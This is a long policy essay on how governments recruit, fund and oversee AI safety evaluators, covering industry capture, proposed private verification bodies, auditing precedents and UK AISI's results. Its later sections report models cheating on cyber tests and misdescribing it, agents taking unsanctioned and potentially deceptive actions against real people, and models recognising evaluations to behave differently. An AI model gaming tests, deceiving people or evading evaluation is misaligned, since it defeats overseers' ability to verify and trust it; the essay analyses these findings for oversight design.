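An evaluator could have a reason to go easy on a developer even with no shares, no plans to join a lab and no sympathy with its culture, because the evaluator wants access to the next model, which the developer owns.

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, made a similar argument about universities in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). Academics who study large AI models depend on the few companies that have the computing power they need. This capture is structural, because it comes from who owns the resources and would persist even if everyone involved had good motives. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that, as a result, researchers do work that is useful to the owner of the infrastructure and do less purely exploratory work.

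Suppose a government evaluator has no legal right to test models, and a blunt public report carries a 10% risk that the developer will refuse to share its next ten models. On average, publishing the report would lose the evaluator one evaluation. A conscientious director might decide that a gentler report serves the public better, and might be right in that case, but a director who reasons this way every time will never publish a blunt report.

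An observer could compare an evaluator's reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission. If the evaluator writes more bluntly about open-weight models with similar faults, the reason may be fear of losing access to closed ones. A Western government may also have political reasons to criticise open-weight models, since many of the strongest are Chinese.

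UK AISI has published striking results about closed models, such as those on Mythos's skill at cyber offence. These are weaker evidence of independence than findings about poor safeguards, because a company that sells AI may not mind a government calling its model exceptionally capable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, so the companies evidently tolerate some criticism, at least when they can respond to it before release.

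The most direct remedy is a legal right of access, which the EU AI Office has and the British and American bodies do not. Recruiting evaluators from universities instead of labs would not remove the problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research by Abdalla and Abdalla showing that a large majority of computer science academics have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever had a connection with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

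### The campaign to keep revolvers out

The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, wants to restrict who gets government jobs. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to AI companies, their lobbying groups or their investors. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reported a total of more than 100, with 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic.

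The group sees this hiring as part of a wider political effort. OpenAI spent $2.22m on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic spent $3.53m, not counting payments to outside firms. Former officials know how government works, and many are likely candidates for powerful posts under the next Democratic president. The Revolving Door Project argues that such a president could not stand up to the industry if its former employees held senior posts, especially in AI policy or procurement. It accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out of government, but says that they could have found other private jobs and that their decision to help AI companies gain political power is revealing.

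The list shows that the companies value former officials, but not what those officials did for the companies while in government. Because the group searched for people who had joined the AI industry, the total doesn't measure how common the move is. The people on the list held senior posts, many of them political, and very few would have run a safety test. The argument applies to evaluators mainly through their expectations, because if government service regularly leads to a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, the people testing those companies' models will know it.

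### Replies

Working at a lab can bias an evaluator for or against a company, and the direction is hard to predict. Defenders of recruiting from the labs can point out that an insider may be a company's harshest critic. Some people leave a lab because they think it is careless, and they know what carelessness to look for. This is a good reason not to treat a lab job as proof of bias, but a person who left in anger may be unfair to one company and too trusting of its rivals. Critics also do not always remain critics. Two of the experts told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising the technology industry, lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act after co-founding the AI company Mistral.

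Another reply is that evaluators and developers may agree because they are both right. Kwak admitted that the hard part of his work was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. One of Wei's interviewees observed that congressional offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could mean experts absorb the industry's views or that some of the extreme proposals were bad, and we can't determine which from the agreement alone.

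How much reliance on insiders matters depends on the kind of finding. When GPT-6.2 Astra got through UK AISI's whole simulated network, the evaluators' outlook could not have changed the result, although it might have influenced which test they built. A shared assumption can do far more damage when evaluators decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so a certifier has more reason than a tester to include people from outside the labs.

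Capture can also be an argument against having specialised regulators at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that governments should mostly rely on general law, such as liability for harm, as courts develop it case by case. That would leave no specialised AI agency to capture. But courts usually act after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback when the damage could be a pandemic. They would also need expert witnesses on AI, drawn from much the same people a specialised agency would hire.

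The strongest reply is that a regulator without insiders depends even more on what companies choose to tell it. Wei and colleagues worry about industry influence, but they call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and they recommend building technical expertise in government as a defence against capture. They also warn that limits on movement between government and industry must still allow government to get the expertise it needs. A ban on hiring recent lab employees would remove most of the shareholdings and many of the old loyalties. But the remaining staff might have to ask the developer which internal tests it had run, with little way of knowing whether the list was complete.

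## The case for private evaluators under public oversight

A government that cannot hire enough experts, or does not trust the ones it could hire, can let private organisations examine AI developers. The government then decides which organisations may do this and checks that they do it properly. The United States already uses this arrangement for company accounts. Private firms audit listed companies, and a board that Congress created in 2002 inspects the auditors.

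Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed something similar for AI developers. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI. He argues that a government regulator is a monopoly and likely to have a monopoly's faults. Many groups besides AI companies would lobby it. Lawyers, for example, could press it to require that a licensed lawyer check any legal work an AI system does. It would probably be slow to adopt AI, which Ball thinks any competent regulator of AI will need. Congress might also underfund it, as happened to the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though that office had support from both parties.

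Pay is a small part of Ball's case. He granted in a footnote that fixed pay scales and slow hiring may make it harder for agencies to recruit, but he left recruitment off his list of problems specific to government because the British and American institutes had by most accounts staffed themselves well. The American center has lost staff since then, which makes the point stronger than he allowed.

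Under his scheme, a legislature would set up a commission of officials and outside appointees to license private regulators. Each regulator would publish its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose a regulator or stay out. A developer that joined would undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer for damages in tort. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose internal model had escaped and done damage.

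Developers would have an obvious reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, and every developer signed up with that regulator would lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore avoid a regulator whose other clients were careless.

This may not be enough. Suppose a lenient regulator lets a company release a model a month early, which is worth $100m to it. There is a 1% chance that another of the regulator's clients causes a disaster and the company loses its protection, which would cost it $2bn. The expected cost of choosing the lenient regulator is $20m, a fifth of the gain. The commission might also hesitate to use its power. If most of the leading labs had chosen the same regulator, revoking that regulator's license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

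### A FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a single private body instead of several competing ones. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

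Hassabis's body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, labs would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, making the body a certifier. It would develop its first tests in consultation with the labs. Later it should be able to write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

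Hassabis's argument relies on pay much more than Ball's does. He wants industry to provide most of the funding because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough compute for large-scale testing. A private body is not bound by civil-service salary limits, and the companies could easily afford to fund it.

A single body would also prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient examiner. But only a handful of labs would fund it, and if three of them provided most of its budget, they could pressure it together without bribing anyone. FINRA is less exposed to this pressure because it has more than 3,000 member firms, few of which could hurt it much by objecting to its fees.

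Hassabis said that what he had heard from the administration about the idea was "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a body like FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likened this agency to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

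### Licensed verifiers in American law

Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had already published a draft bill that would license private evaluators, which they called independent verification organizations (IVOs). When the draft came out in June, Axios noted in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

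The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would apply its audit rules to frontier developers with revenue above $500m. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, each developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It would also have to hire a CAISI-licensed IVO to check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* adds that these audits would happen at least twice a year and whenever CAISI's director requested one.

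An IVO would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the Attorney General. CAISI could revoke an IVO's license if the IVO lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The summary lists no equivalent of Ball's protection for developers, but under the proposal nobody could sue auditors over losses from a model they had audited. This would encourage firms to become auditors, since one catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt them. It would also remove a reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their license would have to be the main one.

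Several states have moved faster than Congress. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes their laws. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate IVOs that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require developers to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law names no authority to license them.

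Connecticut is trying a mild version of Ball's bargain. It will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme, and a company that passes an assessment can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei proposed a different arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. The first of its three steps was for developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The other two were coordination among companies on the pace of progress and cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment.

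An evaluator embedded in a lab could see things that an outside tester misses. She could test a model during the months when the lab uses it only in-house, and ask the engineers which internal tests had gone badly instead of relying on the company's summary for outsiders.

Six days after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. For OpenAI, Kalkar and colleagues record only the pledge. They also cite a Reuters report of 13 October about a dispute over how much the evaluators could publish. Two days later, Anthropic promised the evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues consider vague. The phrase doesn't specify who decides how much access is enough. If Anthropic does, the evaluators have no right to see anything in particular.

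Accenture's role also raises a question about financial conflicts of interest. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Accenture earns much of its revenue by helping businesses adopt technology, including AI, so a similar ban on selling advice to Anthropic would not remove Accenture's interest in the reputation of the products its other clients use.

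Even a candid evaluator might have little effect. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning an event that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1bn of damage. If an evaluator concluded that a model's safeguards were poor but could not show that disaster was imminent, the government would have no grounds to step in.

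### Who chooses the auditor

All these schemes need some way to stop private evaluators from pleasing the companies they judge, and they differ in how much choice they leave to the developer.

| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | What does approval bring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | Private funders | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
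| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody, since there is only one | Mostly the industry | In time, permission to deploy in the US |
| The draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Compliance with the law |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The developer | The developer | Public credibility |

Developers choose the evaluator in three of the four. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies had government approval but still gave top ratings to securities full of bad mortgages.

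The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment on this kind of conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The economists worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. These factories could no longer pick their auditors. The economists assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the technicians'.

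Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

Some auditing firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This matters for AI because the pool of evaluators is small, and private evaluators and governments would both have to recruit from it. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff, and they cite research that warns of a "monoculture" with shared friends and shared ideas about risk. The Gujarat result suggests that the same people can give much better answers if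 someone other than the company being evaluated chooses and pays them.

But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the central fund, the repeat measurements and the bonus. The comparison with AI is also loose, because a chimney's dust emissions can be measured against a legal limit, while the adequacy of a model's safeguards is a matter of judgment. Random assignment does not correct mistakes that evaluators share.

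The market for frontier audits would also be tiny. If the draft Act covered ten developers and five IVOs shared the work equally, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one after a harsh report would halve its business. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to be lenient than an auditor with dozens of factories as clients. Licensing more IVOs would strengthen that incentive because each would have fewer clients.

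### Paying without choosing

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing who carries them out. The law would require developers to pay fees into a common fund. For each evaluation, IVOs would submit plans setting out their questions, their methods and the evidence they needed, and an independent committee would choose among the plans. A developer could object to an IVO only if the IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification.

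There are precedents for compulsory fees. Since 1992, American drug companies have helped pay for the government's review of their products, and listed companies fund the board that inspects their auditors. Voluntary funding is weaker. Meta put $130m into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

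The fund would pay an IVO for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence, and would not pay more for a favourable result or a longer list of faults. This would remove the incentive to flatter a developer or exaggerate its faults. Unlike the bonus in Gujarat, these payments would not reward accuracy. A bonus for accuracy needs a reliable second measurement, which does not exist for many questions about AI.

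Under the proposal, if a developer withheld information, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and the developer could not treat this as a pass. An arbitrator would make binding decisions on disputes over access. The developer could respond to the findings and correct faults, but unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. Every evaluation would end in a public statement of what the IVO had examined, the overall result and its limits. Embedded evaluators could work under the same rules if the committee chose them and the developer had no veto over what they published.

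Evaluators would have to recuse themselves if they or their close relatives owned shares in the company. Ball suggests further limits for his private regulators, such as a cap on the proportion of staff with industry experience and a ban on recent lab employees serving on the regulators' boards. A cap would make a regulator recruit from other fields while still letting it hire people who know the labs.

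Most of this system would have to be built from scratch, including the fund and its committee, an authority to designate IVOs, bodies to certify individual evaluators and institutions to check that the methods work. Each would need people who understand AI evaluation, and for now they would all be recruiting from the same small pool. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to phase the requirements in as the science improves. They would also have IVOs assess AI products in schools, workplaces and public services, not just frontier models, because they think most harm occurs where people use AI. This would also make it easier for IVOs to criticize the labs, since an IVO with many other customers would depend less on any one lab for income.

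### What the overseer has to know

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, shows what can happen when a government delegates technical work that it does not understand well enough. It has long allowed employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturers continue to pay them.

For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee, found that the FAA's delegation of work to Boeing employees created inherent conflicts of interest. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew of problems and did not pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey,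 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The best reason to expect IVOs to do better is that an independent auditor would not have been on Boeing's payroll. An embedded evaluator's position is more like that of Boeing's employees, because she works every day among the people whose product she is judging, and her own employer may depend on the developer's money.

The FAA's ignorance did as much damage as the conflict of interest. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The Seattle Times reported that in Boeing's original safety analysis, the software could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA engineers learned of the change only after the first crash.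 The agency could have kept the review of MCAS for itself, but it would first have had to recognise that the software was dangerous.

An overseer of IVOs would face the same problem. Ball's commission could revoke the license of a private regulator that had ignored a developer's violations, but its staff would first have to recognise a violation that the regulator had missed or excused. Kalkar and colleagues give their overseer more duties. It would decide which kinds of system each IVO was competent to assess, and check that the IVO needed the confidential information it had asked for and could keep a developer's secrets. It would also review in detail a random sample of evaluations, those with the highest stakes and any that had drawn credible complaints.

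Much of this is ordinary regulatory work that lawyers, accountants and security officers can do. But reviewing an evaluation takes people who could have done it themselves, because they have to judge whether the tests could support the conclusion and whether the IVO tested the model hard enough. Reviewing takes fewer of these people than evaluating does. Two audits a year at each of ten developers would produce twenty reports, and a small expert team could read them all closely.

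It is less clear whether that team should also test models. Under the draft Act, CAISI would both license IVOs and evaluate AI systems itself. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid their overseer to run evaluations, because it might have an interest in the results it was supposed to check. If the overseer doubted an IVO's finding, it would call in a panel of other IVOs. In a market of five firms, that panel would consist of the IVO's direct competitors, and some of their staff would be former colleagues of its staff. The ban would also make it harder for the overseer's staff to keep their skills up to date.

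## How much expertise a public certifier needs

A public certifier might need staff who could have trained the model themselves, or it might only need staff who can check developers' claims, as a tax inspector can check a company's accounts without being able to run the company. Hardly any government could match the expertise of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the case for public certification depends on how much a certifier can verify with less.

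### Doing the work and discussing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is enough to do the work of a field, while interactional expertise is only enough to discuss the work competently with those who do it. An engineer who has trained frontier models has contributory expertise in training them. An official who has spent two years talking to such engineers may have only interactional expertise, but she can follow their arguments, ask why they stopped a test early and notice when they avoid the question.

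One person can have both kinds of expertise. A member of UK AISI's red team may be extremely good at breaking a model's safeguards but know about large training runs only from conversation. A certifier could therefore do original work without being able to build a frontier model.

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that interactional expertise stops being enough as AI systems become more opaque. Rost compared six ways of overseeing AI or other dangerous technology, from American courts' handling of sentencing software to the labs' voluntary safety commitments, and asked what keeps overseers from seeing what they need to. The sentencing software is a simple statistical model that its maker keeps secret. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the law forced disclosure.

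A frontier model is harder to oversee because it may recognise a test and behave differently. Rost cites research in which models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. Even an evaluator with access to the weights and training logs might be unable to predict what the model will do in use. Rost says that AI governance now relies on interactional expertise, which "starts to run out" in cases like this.

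Rost offers this as a hypothesis. One analyst made all the ratings. The most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions overseeing them, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

The argument applies to developers as well as regulators. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the engineers who trained it are in much the same position as an official who can only talk to those engineers. A government can narrow the gap in expertise between its own staff and the developer's by hiring better people, but neither group would fully know how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

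The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that outsiders can decide which experts to believe by looking at how they fare in argument with their rivals, what other experts think, how accurate they have been and whether they have conflicts of interest. Rost thinks these criteria lose their meaning when applied to a frontier AI system, because it has no community of peers to compare it with. But they work reasonably well for a developer's claims about its system, because a certifier can ask engineers at universities and rival labs whether the claims convince them.

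### Finding, judging and ruling out

How much skill a certifier needs depends on what it has to conclude. An evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to succeed once. To do that, she has to be good at getting models to perform and know enough about cybersecurity or biology to recognise that the result is dangerous. But even if she is a worse engineer than anyone at the lab, she may still find something its testers missed, because they cannot try everything. Other people can then check her result by repeating the test.

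Judging a developer's safety argument takes broader knowledge. Suppose a company argues that its model can provide little information about making pathogens, that its safeguards would block most attempts to obtain that information, and that monitoring would catch the rest. The certifier has to decide whether the tests support each claim and whether one weakness, such as a jailbreak that also evades the monitoring, would undermine two of them.

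Interactional expertise gives a certifier much of what it needs if the developer has to persuade it. A certifier that can withhold approval until it is convinced can ask the developer to address its doubts, while one that has to prove danger must find the flaw itself. Rost similarly argues that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works inside. But a certifier that rejected every model whose safety argument it could not follow would also block safe models, and the companies would soon complain to ministers.

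Concluding that nobody has missed a serious misalignment is much harder. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and in the worst case it hides them. A certifier can only search for signs of this, and the more likely the search was to detect a misalignment if there was one, the stronger the evidence when it finds nothing.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and a team searches for it and finds nothing. If the team would find such a fault nine times out of ten, the chance that the fault is there falls to about 2%. If the team would find it only three times out of ten, the chance falls to about 15%, so the certifier has learned very little from the search.

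Ten weak searches could make up for this if they were independent, because the chance that all ten would miss the fault would be less than 3%. But teams that trained at the same labs and use the same methods will tend to miss the same things.

A developer has an advantage in finding faults in its own model, because it knows what went into the training and where the model first behaved oddly. An outside team that is less expert than the developer will probably find a smaller share of the faults, and may not know how small. The certifier could estimate that share by having someone else train models with deliberate faults and counting how many its own staff find. The estimate could be too high if planted faults are easier to find than accidental ones, especially accidental ones that the model conceals.

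Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI evaluators because they can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI evaluators have nothing comparable to count. As Rost notes, nuclear inspectors do not have to be as capable as the people they inspect.

### Lessons from nine industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments divide this kind of work in other risky industries. It covers nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, in aviation, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, large online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity. For each, it records who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

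They then rated the industries high, medium or low on seven factors. Where they had no direct measure, they used a rough substitute. For example, they estimated public concern by the number of Google News results, and the rarity of an auditor's skills by the salary for a similar job.

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks to outsiders were large or uncertain, where claims were expensive to verify and where the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with few companies. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation ranked highest. For radio devices and company accounts, governments left most of the work to private auditors.

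Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture for AI:

| Type of audit | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Tests for critical risks that need sensitive information or access to a model's internals | Public bodies, or specialists they appoint |
| Standard benchmarks that need only a model's inputs and outputs | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Audits of how a company manages risk | Private auditors under public oversight |
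| Most audits of a company's security | Private auditors under public oversight |

This division is sensible because it reserves scarce public experts for the tests where a mistake or a leak would do the most harm. But the study describes who audits in each industry and does not measure how well the audits work. It classes aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement at every step, yet the FAA did not understand the software behind the 737 MAX crashes. A government could copy aviation's arrangements and still have a certifier that does not understand what it approves.

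### Counting the staff

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains as risky and as concentrated as it appeared in 2024. They reached this figure by scaling up or down from other industries.

The aviation estimate starts with two FAA divisions that employed 5,140 and 1,354 people. If each division spread its staff evenly over its main tasks, about 1,800 people worked on auditing. The American commercial aircraft industry had an estimated revenue of $63bn, so there were about 29 auditors per billion dollars. The same ratio gives about 720 auditors for the American generative AI industry, which had revenue of $25bn. The reported range is 600–900.

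Estimates of how much expertise a public certifier needs depend heavily on the industry used for comparison. The last column below applies the same ratios to an AI industry with revenue of $100bn.

| Industry used for comparison | Auditing staff | Staff per $bn | AI auditors at $25bn | AI auditors at $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
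| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 14 | 250–400 | 1,000–1,600 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 400–800 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Revenue is a poor guide to how many auditors AI needs. If the industry grew from $25bn to $100bn because more people subscribed to the same models, the aviation rule would require four times as many auditors to do the same tests. If a price war then halved revenue, the rule would require only half of those auditors. Stein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the size of the industry does not necessarily reflect the demand for audits.

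Some of the inputs are also questionable. The nuclear ratio uses sales of cybersecurity for nuclear plants, which the paper puts at $360m. Dividing 36 staff by that figure gives 100 auditors per billion dollars, not 67, which would raise the estimate for AI to 2,500. For accounting, the count includes two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who help oversee the board that inspects auditors, but not the board's own staff.

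Their other estimate is more useful, because it starts from the work involved in auditing one new model. They asked specialists at labs, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people each part of an audit would take, and got 11 responses. If the risks proved high, the resulting estimate was that within one to three years each of four kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people for a month:

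- attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous knowledge
- tests of what the model can do, or tends to do, with extra tools
- studies of how people behave when they use it
- studies of its wider effects on society

Running all four tests on one model would take 40 to 400 person-months, and judging the evidence from them would take 3 to 20. A hundred specialists who did nothing else could supply 1,200 person-months a year, enough to test between 3 and 30 models or to judge the evidence on between 60 and 400.

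These estimates are guesses by a few people in 2024, and the ranges are very wide. But the difference between reviewing evidence and testing a model thoroughly is large at both ends of the range. A public body of roughly UK AISI's present size could probably review the evidence on every frontier model, although it might have to choose which ones to test thoroughly itself.

The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, which puts it at the bottom of the range based on medical devices and far below the range based on aviation. The American estimates apply most directly to CAISI, which has a few dozen people.

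### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. Its red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

In their safety documents, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities. These credits are better evidence than the institute's own count, since a company has little reason to credit a government body with finding a fault that does not exist.

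When Rishi Sunak announced the institute, critics said it might duplicate work the companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. The institute's evaluators could not have built these models, but they found vulnerabilities that the developers had left in them, which answers that criticism fairly well.

But the number of faults found does not show how many remain. Two evaluators could estimate this roughly by searching the same model separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and four of them are the same. The second evaluator has found a third of the first one's faults, which suggests that its 10 are about a third of the total. The model would then have about 30 faults, of which the two evaluators have found 18. The true total would be higher if both tended to find the same easy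 faults.

UK AISI has also tested how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on its own simulated networks. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. By December a model had got through the harder Zero Energy network.

Rost treats results like these as a sign that models are overtaking the people who evaluate them. The results also show that evaluators can measure a skill greater than their own. Designing a realistic network takes expertise, but once it is built, the staff can see how far a model gets.

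Even when a model solves a problem, evaluators have to check how it did so. In another set of cyber tests, the institute asked five models to find hidden pieces of text as proof that they had solved each problem. All five cheated in some runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who only counted the pieces of text would have overstated what the models could do.

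The institute said that cheating did not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that evaluation may not become harder with every new model. How the developer had trained the model mattered a great deal. UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about training, so they can measure how often a model cheats but will struggle to explain why or predict whether the next model will cheat.

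Asking the models whether they had cheated was not reliable, because they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating and warned that that model might have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. A certifier that relied on such a monitor would need to know how much cheating it misses.

### From test results to a certificate of alignment

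In July 2026, UK AISI ran a test of AI agents' capabilities that also revealed how they behave. It gave the agents live internet access during cybersecurity challenges because a real attacker would have it. From 25 to 28 July, some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. None of the attempts succeeded, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

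UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off, took the other two. Scientific American explained that the institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they had not broken out of a sealed test environment. The institute called one sequence involving Mythos its clearest example yet of an agent behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically asked to.

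This was both an important finding about the model's behaviour and a failure of the institute's controls. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests. It could then resume most of its evaluations. A certifier therefore also needs security engineers who can contain the systems it tests. If it had to stop testing for several weeks, it would have to delay releases or approve models it had not fully examined.

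A clean result in these runs also proves little. Five of the seven models did nothing unsanctioned, but if the institute divided the runs evenly, each model had only about 17. A model that misbehaves in 16% of such runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 17 without an incident, so a certifier could not be confident that those five models misbehave less often than that.

More runs would help. After 122 clean runs of a single model, the certifier could say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than about 2.4% of the time, and after 3,000, less than 0.1%. Even that may be too often for a widely used model. At a rate of 0.1%, a model that does a million such tasks a day would misbehave 1,000 times.

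All these figures hold only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The New York Times reported that UK AISI is studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. If they do, 3,000 clean runs might show only that the model recognised the test each time. Recruiting more people from the labs would not resolve this doubt, because the labs have not resolved it either.

A certifier with UK AISI's skills could refuse approval to a model that showed a dangerous capability or had weak safeguards. It could also state which signs of misalignment it had looked for, what access it had and how many planted faults its staff had caught in trials. But it could not honestly certify that a model has no serious misalignment, so a law that made release depend on such a certificate would require an assurance that nobody can yet give.

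## Whether governments can recruit and keep evaluators

Low pay cannot be the whole reason CAISI struggled to recruit, because Britain pays its evaluators about as much as the United States does and has hired several times as many. Michael Kratsios told Congress that CAISI struggled because model testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and he was right about the pay gap.

### What evaluators earn

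UK AISI has five pay levels below senior leadership. NIST advertised several jobs in February 2026, including two for CAISI evaluators. The table converts pounds to dollars at $1.33 per pound.

| Post | Advertised pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$100,000 |
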